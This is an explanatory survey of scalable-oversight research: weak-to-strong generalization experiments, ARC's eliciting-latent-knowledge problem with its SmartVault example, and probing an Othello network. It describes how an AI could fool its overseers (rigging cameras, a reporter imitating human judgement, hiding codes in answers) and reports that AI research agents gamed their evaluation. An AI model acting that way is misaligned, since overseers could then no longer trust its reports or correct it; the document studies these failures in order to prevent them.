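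In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested errors that do depend on the input. They trained a small language model on correct labels for half of a dataset, had it label the other half, and then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. The small model, or weak supervisor, stands in for people who have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Here $C$ is the correct label and $J$ is the small model's answer. The researchers hoped that the student had already learned how to do the task from its earlier training on text, so that the labels only had to indicate which task to do.

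To measure the result, the team also trained the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}},$$

where each term is an accuracy on correctly labelled test data. A student that copies its supervisor on every input has a PGR of 0, and one that does as well as if it had trained on correct labels has a PGR of 1.

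"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" includes a smaller experiment on images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which was right 56.6 per cent of the time. The student was a linear probe on the activations of DINO, a stronger vision network that had learned from images without labels. The probe reached 74.9 per cent when trained on correct labels and 64.2 per cent when trained on AlexNet's. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is therefore (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6), or about 0.42. A higher PGR does not always mean a more accurate student. With a weaker version of DINO, the PGR was 0.58 but the probe reached only 60.7 per cent, because even correct labels took it only to 63.7 per cent.

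The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute differed by a factor of up to ten million. Students almost always outperformed their supervisors, though the margin depended on the task.

The language tasks were 22 sets of yes-or-no questions about things like ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text. GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supplied the labels, and larger students tended to recover more.

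In chess, the models had to find the best move in a puzzle. Students with the smallest supervisors had a PGR near zero. The PGR could exceed 40 per cent when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student, but for a given supervisor it fell as the student grew. Training on weak labels even made some large students worse at the puzzles than they were before any puzzle training. Training in steps, with each model labelling puzzles for a slightly larger one, improved the results.

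The third task was reward modelling, in which the model predicts which of two ChatGPT replies people prefer. Students usually recovered about 10 per cent of the gap and almost never more than 20. This task is the closest to how developers align models. Its "correct" labels are people's preferences, so even a student with a PGR of 1 would have learned only human judgement.

### Which errors the student copies

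After ordinary training on weak labels, students often agreed with their supervisor more frequently than the supervisor was right, so they must have shared some of its errors. They may not have copied all of these, since two models trained on correct labels can both get a hard question wrong. Larger students shared fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to fit the labels. This counts against a simple version of the inheritance argument, in which a more capable learner always reproduces more of the errors.

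The order in which students learned is more informative. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy was highest would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points compared with the end of training, but finding that moment requires correct labels, which would not be available in practice. The student seems to have first learned something close to $C$ and then begun to learn how $J$ differs from it. That fits Tyre's guess that simpler concepts come first, but gives little support to his hope that they last. Burns and colleagues expect that with unlimited data, ordinary training would lead the student to imitate the supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero.

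They also found that a student model's activations can hold information about the right answer that its outputs don't reflect. On some of the language tasks, a linear probe fitted to correct labels on the original large model's last layer was right 72 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent when they retrained the whole model on correct labels. When they trained the model on weak labels and then fitted a new probe to correct ones, the probe was right 78 per cent of the time, noticeably more often than the weakly trained model's own answers. Training on flawed labels had made the target concept easier to read from the activations, but finding the right direction still required correct labels.

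### Rewarding the student's confidence

To reduce copying, the team changed the training objective so that the student could hold on to its own opinion. Let $f(x)$ be the student's probability that the answer is yes, and $w(x)$ the supervisor's. Let $\hat f(x)$ be the student's opinion rounded to 1 or 0, with a cut-off that makes half of each batch a yes. The confidence loss is

$$L = \text{CE}\big(f(x),\; (1-\alpha)\,w(x) + \alpha \hat f(x)\big),$$

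where CE is the log loss between the student's prediction and the target after the comma. For the largest students, $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 0.75 during the first fifth of training.

Suppose the supervisor assigns "yes" a probability of 0.2, the student assigns it 0.7, and the cut-off is 0.5. In ordinary training the target is 0.2, which moves the student towards "no". With $\alpha = 0.75$ the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, so training makes the student slightly more confident in "yes".

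This raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. Students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, and in a few cases they agreed with the correct labels more often than with the labels they had trained on. Smaller students did slightly worse than before. The rounding rule also requires a rough estimate of the share of answers that should be yes.

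The formula does not refer to $C$. The added term makes the student more confident in whichever answer it already favours, which on these tasks was usually the true one. If the student already favoured its labellers' opinion, the term would make it more confident in that opinion.

### When the errors are easy to copy

Burns and colleagues tested how the kind of labelling error affects what students learn. They flipped some correct labels, matching a weak model's error rate but varying which labels were wrong. When the flips were random, students often kept improving throughout training. When the flips fell on the longest questions, students learned the pattern much faster than they learned a real weak model's errors.

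In a more controlled version, the supervisor and student were both linear probes on the same network's activations, but the supervisor could use only some of those activations. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly, and it did little better than the supervisor. When the labels instead had random errors at the same rate, the student did much better.

The most extreme test added the supervisor's label to every question, in a sentence beginning "I think this is", so the student only had to repeat that label. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original questions to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

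This matters because people's errors may be much easier for a future model to copy than a small model's errors were for these students. A language model that has learned from human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, but its training did not prepare it to predict a small model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues say that this difference may make their results too optimistic. A reader of *Alignment By Default* raised the same problem, that a language model may already have $J$ before it sees a rating.

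The other limit they discuss is that the student's pretraining text already contained human judgements, including answers to questions much like those in the tests, so the right answers may have been unusually easy to elicit. Knowledge that no person has written down could be harder to elicit. The image experiment partly addresses this worry, since DINO had never seen a label and its probe still recovered about 40 per cent of the gap, but recognising what is in a picture is still something people can do.

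These tests also measured accuracy on ordinary inputs. Burns and colleagues did not train another system using a student as the reward model, so the results don't show how many of the student's remaining errors such a system would find.

### Theory and methods since 2023

Later theory has mostly explained when students outperform their supervisors. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed a two-layer image network that learns from a simpler, linear one. With plenty of data, the student corrects some of the supervisor's labels early in training, but further training can make it worse, much as happened with OpenAI's students. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also advises against training for too long on weak labels, and concludes that the main limits on the student come from the weak model and the training objective.

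*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) relates the student's expected gain to how much it disagrees with its supervisor. The analysis suggests that less uncertain predictions can help, which gives the confidence loss some theoretical support. Disagreement alone can't be enough, since a student could also disagree with its supervisor's correct answers.

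According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), earlier theories assume that the student has more capacity than the supervisor, trains under different constraints, or stops early. If early stopping is what keeps the student from inheriting the supervisor's errors, a developer has to know when to stop, and there are no correct labels to check against for a question like whether people are happy.

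*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) is closer to the case of the staged scenes. It studies supervisors and unlabelled data that share a bias, such as a demographic trait that happens to correlate with the label. It proposes retraining the student on the examples that the student is most confident about. Like the confidence loss, this works only if the student's confident answers are mostly right.

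*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested four earlier methods on newer and much smaller models. A 0.5-billion-parameter model labelled pairs of chat replies for a 4-billion-parameter model. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning the methods and reached a PGR of at most 0.23. This suggests that the difficulty with preferences was not limited to OpenAI's models and data.

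The team then gave the problem to nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed and tested their own methods and reached 0.97 after five more days. The agents could have their predictions scored as often as they liked, and they found several ways to game the evaluation, so 0.97 probably overestimates how well the methods would do elsewhere. The best method also worked for checking mathematics and computer code. Another worked for mathematics but failed on code.

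One of the agents' methods, which had a PGR of 0.78, directly targets systematic errors. It estimates how often the weak labels are wrong for different kinds of example, using features such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the strong model's answer changes with the wording of the prompt. It then uses Bayes' rule to combine each label with the strong model's own prediction.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the strong model gives reply A a 30 per cent chance of being better, and the supervisor picks A. On easy pairs, the supervisor picks A in 90 per cent of the cases where A is better and in 10 per cent of those where B is. The chance that A is better rises to

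$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1} \approx 0.79.$$

Now suppose that on pairs where A is much longer, the supervisor picks A in 90 per cent of the cases where A is better, but also in 80 per cent of the cases where B is better. The same label then raises the chance that A is better only to 0.33. The method discounts the supervisor's preference for long replies without anyone having to identify that preference.

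However, the method can detect that bias only if the strong model doesn't share it, because the strong model's judgment is the only one available to compare with the labels. When the team tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system and data, the score improved by half a point, which was within the noise. The team thinks the model's own preferences, at least as measured, were too weak to correct the labels.

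## The diamond in the vault: training a model to report what it knows

In OpenAI's experiments, the students' activations often held better information than their answers did, but the researchers needed correct labels to find it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to get such information out of a model when nobody can supply those labels. They wrote for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical work on AI alignment. Researchers now call the problem ELK, after the title's initials.

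### The vault, the predictor and the reporter

An AI system runs the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that guards a diamond. The system's core is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a sequence of actions, and outputs the footage the camera will record if the vault carries them out. People judge the predicted footage, another model learns to predict their judgements, and a search picks the actions that should get the best judgement. People can't follow most of the action sequences, but they can see whether there is a diamond at the end of the video.

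The search may therefore choose actions that replace the diamond with a fake or put a picture of it in front of the camera. This is the same problem as the staged happy scenes, and extra cameras help only until the search finds a plan that fools all of them. But to predict that a rigged camera will keep showing a diamond, the predictor must somehow take the rigging into account. To get at that information, Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, a second output module that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answers are honest, people can reject a bad plan without understanding how the theft works.

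"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" has no formal definition of what the predictor "knows", but it lists conditions that would make a case convincing. Some feature of the predictor's computation has to track where the diamond is and make its predictions more accurate. A successful probe is not enough to show this, because it can pick up information that the network never uses. The predictor must also understand what people mean when they ask about the diamond.

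The questions are deliberately easy. A model that represents the world as constantly changing physical fields should still report that a chair is the same one as a minute ago. If someone has swapped the chair for a lookalike, the answer "nothing has happened to it" is plainly wrong. Christiano and colleagues set aside borderline cases and questions about whether a future is good. They hope that straightforward answers about whether people are safe would be enough, because people could then work out the harder questions over time.

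### Two reporters with the same training score

The obvious way to train the reporter is on labeled cases that people fully understand. A weak AI system could operate the vault during training, so that people would easily notice any tampering. Developers could then hope that the reporter stays honest when a stronger system takes over.

To see what else it might learn, Christiano and colleagues suppose that both the predictor and the people reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables with rules for how likely each value of a variable is, given the variables it depends on. The people's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space.

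A direct translator searches those points for the diamond and converts its position into one of the people's values. A human simulator ignores the points and works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the predicted footage alone.

| What happens | Footage | Label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
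| A thief takes it behind a crooked photograph | Crooked photograph | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it while the camera receives a perfect recording | Diamond | Left out of training | No | Yes |

Both reporters answer every labelled case correctly, so they have the same training loss. Adding the perfect recording to the training data would not help, because a labeller who watched the footage would answer "yes" and training would penalise the translator. The simulator computes $J$. The translator gives $C$ only as far as the predictor represents it correctly, so it will miss any theft that the predictor misses.

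Christiano and colleagues mostly assume flawless labels, because the problem remains even then. If something else about training favoured the translator, training could still produce it despite a few labelling mistakes. A translator that needed 10,000 labels could tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000, but one that needed a billion would require extraordinarily careful labelling. They suggest penalising only answers that a labeller is confident are wrong, having an AI critic point out how the labeller might be mistaken, and rechecking the few labels that influence the reporter most. These measures allow for less accurate labelling, but they still depend on someone being able to recognise the mistake.

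### Better-informed labellers

A person who plans a theft knows more about it than someone who watches the video. Developers could therefore have people operate the vault, try to fool the other labellers, and label their own attempts. Suppose people could think of 100 flaws in the camera's software, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 will see nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates this observer will give the incorrect answer.

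However, a reporter could imitate a more careful observer who checks all 100 flaws. It would then match the operator's labels whenever the predictor detected the tampering. It would still miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no person knows, because the human model of the world doesn't represent that fact.

The next step is to teach people the missing facts. AI assistants could help them do experiments, consider arguments and learn new science, so that they could label harder cases. Christiano and colleagues assume that such assistants can be made safe and honest, which is itself an open problem. They object that this approach may take too much computation. Training adjusts a network to predict well, whether or not anyone could follow the adjustments, and it may acquire some knowledge with less computation than science that people understand. Training a network to predict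 how proteins fold, for example, may take much less computation than training one that can also explain why. They want a method that takes only slightly more computation than training the predictor alone, and within that limit people might never learn everything the predictor has learned.

A more speculative scheme, imitative generalisation, would skip the science and search directly for the changes to people's model of the world that let them predict best. People would then adopt those changes. But the best model might have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", so people using it could predict the footage but not say whether the diamond was in it. This is Arbital's ontology identification problem, and Christiano and colleagues regard Wentworth's pointers problem as essentially the same. They suspect that people who studied such a model long enough would recognise which parts of it corresponded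 to diamonds. But they can't say how to check this for an arbitrary model, so they still need another way to favour the translator.

### Penalties on size and computation time

Training can also take account of how a reporter works. Let $L$ be its loss on the labelled questions, $R$ a penalty that depends on its structure, and $\lambda$ the weight of that penalty. Training then minimises

$$L + \lambda R.$$

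Since both reporters have the same $L$, the one with the smaller $R$ wins.

Suppose $R$ measures the reporter's size. With a small predictor, a translator may be smaller than a human simulator, because it needs only a mapping between two sets of variables, while the simulator has to contain a model of how people reason. That model has a fixed size, but the mapping may grow with the predictor, so the translator may be the larger of the two when the predictor is large.

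Christiano and colleagues work this out for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. They imagine people who see only the number of live cells in each large block and think in terms of a few kinds of object, such as one that moves diagonally by one cell per step. The predictor tracks individual cells. To report whether an object is present, the translator needs the exact pattern of cells that makes it up, while the human simulator needs only the object's size and behaviour. A pattern in a 3 × 3 square takes nine bits to describe and one in a 1,000 × 1,000 square can take a million, but the description "moves diagonally by one cell per step" stays the same length. If the objects are large enough, the translator is larger than the human simulator, so a penalty on size selects the simulator.

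Penalizing computation time is more promising. A human simulator has to work through a person's reasoning to answer each question, while a translator can use what the predictor has already computed. But in a predictor with $10^{13}$ variables, looking up a fact might mean combining a great many of them. The simulator's task doesn't grow with the predictor unless the training cases require very difficult reasoning about what a person would conclude.

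Some inferences, like reading an encrypted message, are practically impossible, but the translator can't make them either. Training would have to include questions that take the simulator a lot of computation to answer and the translator only a little. Christiano and colleagues did not find a way to guarantee this, but they could not rule one out, and they say this approach leaves much more hope than the attempts they discuss before it.

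### Where the reporter looks

The human simulator needs the predicted footage, which the predictor computes last, while the translator can use earlier results. Suppose a thief hides the theft behind a fake screen that later tears. The predictor computes that the diamond is gone before it computes that the screen will tear. The translator can report the theft at that point, but the simulator needs the later result to determine whether a viewer would notice anything. Developers could therefore penalise reporters for relying on later parts of the computation.

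But a reporter can save even more time by answering "yes" as soon as it can tell that either the diamond will be safe or people will think it is. For example, a thief might rig the camera first and go ahead only if nobody will ever find out. Once the camera is rigged, it may still be unclear whether the theft will happen, but it is already clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, so the reporter answers "yes" without working out whether the theft will happen.

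Another difference is that a translator works with only one predictor. It might find the diamond by checking whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, a rule that gives meaningless answers if those variables come to represent something else. A human simulator works with any predictor that produces footage in the same format, so developers could penalise reporters that work with many predictors.

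A simulator can get around this by checking whether it is attached to the right predictor and outputting nonsense if it isn't. The check is easy if the predictor has a short description. A simulation of physics, for example, might have a huge number of variables that all follow a few laws, which would make translation hard and the check easy.

### Checking answers against one another

Comparing answers across many situations can expose a human simulator even if each answer looks plausible on its own. Suppose some harmless-looking action, $X$, corrupts the camera's memory. The predictor has learned this and gives a 49 per cent chance of tampering after $X$, while people think the chance is 1 per cent. Both the predictor and people give a 1 per cent chance that the vault really stops the thief.

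After $X$, the predictor assigns about a 50% chance to footage of a diamond. A person would see two equally unlikely explanations for such footage, so a simulator divides those cases evenly between them.

| After $X$, the chance of | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 25% | 49% |
| The diamond being safe | 25% | 1% |
| Both, according to the reporter | Below 1% | About 0.5% |
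| Both, if the two were independent | About 6% | About 0.5% |

In the simulator's answers, tampering and successful defence almost never occur together. This pattern comes from how a person reasons backwards from footage, not from anything in the vault. Once the person accepts one explanation, they no longer need the other. Developers could penalise reporters whose answers show such patterns.

A dishonest reporter might respond by simulating a person and then adjusting its answers to remove the suspicious correlations. This requires a rough estimate of where people's predictions go wrong, but it may not require the whole predictor. If the human model has size $N$ and the predictor has size $10^{12}N$, an intermediate model of size $2N$ could identify many of the human errors with a tiny fraction of the computation that translation requires.

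Christiano and colleagues say that this argument is "very far from watertight", and some consistency check may yet make honesty the cheapest policy. It is less likely that consistency alone could settle the matter, since a false story can be consistent too. (Contrast-consistent search, a later method for language models, relies on a much simpler check involving statements and their negations.)

### Worst case and average case

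In all these arguments, a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a situation in which it would produce a dishonest reporter. The breaker doesn't have to show that the situation is likely. Christiano and colleagues set this standard because a method that works on present systems may fail, perhaps with little warning, soon after AI systems surpass people in important areas. They also note that they can test many ideas on paper in the time it would take to try one experimentally, and that experimenters can use a counterexample to decide what to look for.

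One argument for accepting a less complete solution is that some of the counterexamples are unusual. They show that a predictor could work in a way that defeats the method, but not that training tends to produce such predictors. Christiano and colleagues concede that their example of a predictor built on ever lower levels of physics isn't particularly realistic. Real networks often encode concepts like "tree" simply, and in experiments with models trained to give false answers in some contexts, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* found that linear probes usually recovered what the model knew. If future predictors are similar, a modest preference for simple reporters might be enough. Developers might also be able to rely on weaker systems, which people can still supervise, until those systems help solve the problem.

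Christiano and colleagues say that if they had to rely on existing ideas, they would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and reject a plan if any of them reported tampering. If each of ten reporters missed 30 per cent of thefts independently, all ten would miss only about six thefts in a million. But if all ten were human simulators, they would miss the same thefts, so ten would catch no more than one.

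It seems reasonable to accept a method that works only for the kinds of predictor that training actually produces. But for those predictors, the reporter must be reliable on the plans that a powerful search would select, which is a much harder test than a random sample. A reporter with a low average error can still fail this test, because searching for plans that look good makes its rare errors common, as it does with a reward model's.

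### The prize contest

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center invited other people to act as builders. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training method that survived all the counterexamples described so far. A method could win without solving the problem, as long as the breaker needed a new counterexample to defeat it.

According to the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the first round drew 30 proposals from 25 people, and eight of them shared $70,000. Its *ELK prize results* reports a final total of 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, though the maximum was $50,000, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The number and quality of the entries surprised the judges, but most entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered.

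One group of entries proposed rewarding varied answers, on the reasoning that a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same, while the translator distinguishes a safe diamond from a hidden theft. But a simulator can also vary its answers by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the footage. These entries received honourable mentions at most.

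Other entrants therefore proposed rewarding only useful variation. A second AI system would use the reporter's answers to guess the predictor's activations, and the reporter would get a higher reward when the guesses improved. The simplest way to cheat is to hide a code in the wording of the answers. If the designers prevent that, the reporter can put the code in facts that people can't check. The question that matters is whether tampering has occurred, and this is one of those facts, so the reward may encourage false answers to it.

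A different proposal used continuity, penalising large changes in the answers when the predictor's state changes only a little. This should favour the translator over the human simulator. For example, thieves might make a series of attempts, each time putting a screen with a false picture in front of the camera twice as fast as before. In the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames and leaves no trace in the footage. The translator gives much the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts, while the human simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe".

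This fails if small changes in the predictor's state can represent large changes in the world. For example, a predictor might store its beliefs as sentences, where inserting "not" barely changes the sentence but reverses its meaning. The Alignment Research Center had not found a definition of continuity that avoided such cases.

### Would a solution prove too much?

Some critics argued that a fully automatic solution would be implausibly powerful. They imagined a method that takes a predictor and labelled answers to a question in some easy cases, and returns a reporter. The reporter is guaranteed never to output "yes" when the true answer is "no", and to output "yes" correctly in at least one case outside the easy set.

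If such a method exists, developers can add the newly answered cases to the easy set and run the method again. As long as some cases remain, each run is guaranteed to answer another case, so the process appears to stop only when the reporter can handle every case. The critics found this hard to believe, because extending a concept to strange situations seems to require knowledge of what people care about.

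The critics' example is a surgical robot that turns a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog's organs work, but it starves because it can't digest any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond is as good as the original. A reporter that had learned "healthy" and "in the vault" from ordinary cases would have to treat the reversal as important for the dog but not for the diamond. The critics asked how it could have learned this distinction if every training label answered a plain factual question. They did not claim to have proved the method impossible.

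The argument has at least two technical gaps. One is that solving a new case each round does not guarantee that the process ever reaches every case. For example, if a program classifies texts of up to 100,000 characters, each round could extend it only to texts that are one character longer and end in an extra space. It would gain new cases forever without learning to classify any longer text that does not end in a space. A guarantee that each round solves a fixed fraction of the remaining cases would avoid this, but that is a much stronger requirement.

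The other gap is that every round must be perfectly safe. If each round has a 99.9 per cent chance of adding no false answers, the chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without one is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 per cent. The rounds also treat the reporter's guesses as if they were as good as the original labels. A reporter should become less confident as it moves further from the cases people labelled, and could stop answering altogether.

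That last possibility is the most important reply for ELK. A reporter doesn't need an answer for every arrangement of molecules. It can say that a case is ambiguous, and the vault can choose a plan that leaves the diamond in an ordinary, recognisable state. The critics would respond that knowing when to call a case ambiguous also takes knowledge of human values, as the dog example suggests. That is a difficulty for anyone who wants a complete guarantee of truth, which is what the critics' argument concerns. But Christiano and colleagues ask only that the reporter not give an answer that the model clearly knows to be worse than another. If the model predicts that the dog will starve, the reporter should still answer honestly when asked directly whether the dog will be able to eat.

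### Interpretations that make the labels true

Another criticism comes from logic, where an interpretation assigns things to the words of a language, and a sentence is true under an interpretation if those things are as the sentence says. Training a translator can be seen as searching for an interpretation that assigns parts of the predictor to words and makes the labellers' answers true.

Many interpretations will do. Suppose the reporter reads ten variables in the predictor, each of which is 0 or 1. They have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible states, and a rule for "the diamond is there" assigns yes or no to each state. If the labels settle the answer for 100 of them, the number of rules that fit is

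$$2^{1024 - 100} = 2^{924}.$$

One of these rules may be the intended one. Most of the others are arbitrary, and some may link "diamond" to variables unrelated to diamonds.

A reporter could even work out what the labellers would say, then look for an interpretation of the predictor that made their answers true. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, a standard formal language, is true under some interpretation. Logicians know how to construct one, although they can also choose the objects the sentences describe. A large predictor might provide enough material for a reporter to do something similar. Such a reporter would technically be translating, yet its answers would be no more reliable than a human simulator's. Similarly, Sutter and co-workers fitted a complex enough mapping even to a random network.

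Arbitrary interpretations depend on coincidences in the training data, so one reply is that new labels will rule out many of them and a penalty on complexity will rule out more. But the procedure that first predicts the labellers' answers doesn't depend on coincidences, and it will keep fitting new labels as long as it predicts the labellers well.

A better test is to change the predictor's state and see what else changes. The Alignment Research Center describes a prize-winning proposal of this kind by Abram Demski. Someone picks a question and an answer different from the reporter's, and an algorithm finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give that answer. The predictor then recomputes everything that depends on the changed part, and the reporter answers further questions. If the changed variables represent the diamond, changing them to remove it should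 also change the predicted footage. If the reporter's interpretation is arbitrary, the consequences would probably make little sense.

The critic who raised the problem proposed training the reporter on the judgements of experts in interpretability, who study how networks compute their outputs. The experts would say what particular parts of the predictor represent, and could follow those parts from early in training, when the network is simpler. Training would then favour reporters that are consistent with the predictor's structure. The critic acknowledged that reporters would also learn any systematic errors in the experts' interpretations.

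Christiano and colleagues regard interpretability as closely related to training a reporter. In the hardest cases, a correct interpretation may be more complicated than the predictor itself, and experts could then easily invent the structure they hope to find. They would need criteria for choosing between interpretations, probably how well the interpretations fit together and how simple they are. If anyone could state those criteria precisely, developers could train a reporter on them directly.

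The critic also objected to making truth the target, since a reporter that had to discover the truth itself would be doing science rather than translating. That seems right, but the disagreement is mostly about words, because Christiano and colleagues never ask the reporter to know more than the predictor does.

### From consistent answers to reasons

The approach Christiano and colleagues found most exciting was to examine why a reporter's answers are consistent. Suppose a reporter reports that a diamond in the room after 10 minutes is usually still there after 11. A translator could be consistent about this because the predictor has a neuron for each of the two facts and a strong connection between them. A human simulator is consistent because it searches for a story that a person would find consistent. If developers could identify the reason, they could prefer reporters whose consistency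 comes from the predictor. But nobody had a good definition of a reason, or an algorithm that would use one.

The Alignment Research Center's next major project tried to formalise the presumption of independence, which it described as central to its approach to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The presumption is to treat two things as unrelated until someone finds a connection. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the guard is away and a 10 per cent chance that the camera fails, the first estimate of the chance of both is 1 per cent. Learning that the same thief might arrange both raises that estimate. On this view, a reason is something that changes the estimate, and it can be useful without being a proof.

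A theory of this kind might help developers check whether the predicted footage of the vault shows a diamond for the usual reason, which is that a diamond is in front of a working camera. They could then notice an unusual cause without first translating it into human terms. The check would raise false alarms, because some unusual causes are harmless, and it could miss tampering if the examples used to define "usual" included tampering.

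In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 per cent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 per cent. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such a solution.

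## An Othello network: finding the board when the encoding is unknown

The vault is a thought experiment about a predictor that nobody has built. Researchers have studied a much simpler predictor in detail, a network that continues lists of moves in the board game Othello. A short computer program can replay any list of moves and output what is on every square, so the labels for the target concept, $C$, are exact and don't depend on human judgement. But nobody knows in advance how the network represents the board.

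Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour, so the disc on a square can change colour many times in a game.

### Probes for black, white and empty squares

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Its input was a list of square names such as "C5" and "E6", with no board, colours or rules. Its top-ranked move was illegal 93 per cent of the time before training and 0.01 per cent after. To check whether it had memorised games, the team trained another copy, leaving out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error rate was still 0.02 per cent.

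A network could perhaps predict legal moves using rules of thumb about which moves tend to follow which. Li and colleagues tested whether their network tracked the board by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did only a little better on the trained network than on an untrained one. Probes with one hidden layer, which can compute non-linear functions, got almost every square right. The team concluded that the network represented the board non-linearly.

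A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. They labelled each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"), and linear probes then worked better than the non-linear ones had. The table gives each probe's error rate at the layer where it did best.

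| Probe | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Non-linear: black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear: mine, theirs, empty | Not tested | 0.4% |
| Linear, on an untrained network | 26.7% | 63.0% |

The last row is puzzling because Nanda and colleagues give a 63 per cent error rate for an untrained network, while always guessing "empty" would be wrong for only about 47 per cent of squares. Their main result doesn't depend on this figure, because both kinds of linear probe read the same trained network.

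### One disc through two moves

In Li's notation, a game can start with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black plays C5, which traps the disc on D5 and turns it black. White replies with E6, which traps the disc on E5 and turns it white. The disc on D4 stays black throughout.

| Position | Player to move | D4 | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After black plays C5 | White | Black, "theirs" | Black, "theirs" |
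| After white plays E6 | Black | Black, "mine" | White, "theirs" |

The disc on D4 stays black, but its description changes from "theirs" to "mine" because it is now black's turn. The disc on E5 changes colour but remains "theirs". A probe for colour therefore has to give the same answer for two different values of the network's code on D4, and different answers for the same value on E5.

Let $m$ be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let $t$ be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black when $m \times t = 1$. A linear probe that reads both numbers computes a score

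$$s = am + bt + k,$$

which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), have scores that add up to $2k$. So do the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Since $2k$ can't be both positive and negative, no choice of $a$, $b$ and $k$ gets all four right.

This also roughly accounts for the size of the errors. If about 47 per cent of squares are occupied, a probe that finds every empty square but guesses the colours at random will be wrong on about 23.5 per cent of squares. The error rates in the two papers were 20.4 and 25.0 per cent.

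In hindsight, describing discs as the current player's or the opponent's suits the network's task better than describing them as black or white. The legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is, and they stay the same if all the colours and the turn are swapped. Nanda and colleagues also found that some of the network's attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the list of moves, drew only on the current player's moves and others only on the opponent's.

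A researcher who had tried only linear probes for black and white could have concluded that the network barely tracked the board. Even with perfect labels and an exact concept, the probe was too weak to translate between the researcher's description of the board and the network's. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". They imagine a physics model with a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, depending on which quantity we think is natural. For concepts such as happiness, researchers have no list of alternative descriptions to try, and they are much less likely to notice that they need a different one.

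### When the probe does the work

A non-linear probe has no trouble with the colours. Let $[z]$ stand for $z$ when $z$ is positive and for 0 otherwise, which is what a common kind of hidden unit computes. Then

$$[m + t - 1] + [-m - t - 1]$$

is 1 for a black disc and 0 for a white one. Two hidden units per square are enough, so a probe could report colours accurately even if the network never computed them.

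In principle, a strong enough probe could even replay the game itself, because the list of moves determines the whole board and the activations might merely preserve that list. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, raises this possibility about the original experiment. The untrained network provides some evidence against it. Its activations also carry traces of the moves, but Li's non-linear probes of that network got at least 25.4 per cent of squares wrong, hardly better than the linear ones. The trained network must therefore have done most of the tracking of which discs had changed owner, though the probe may have supplied the last step from ownership to colour.

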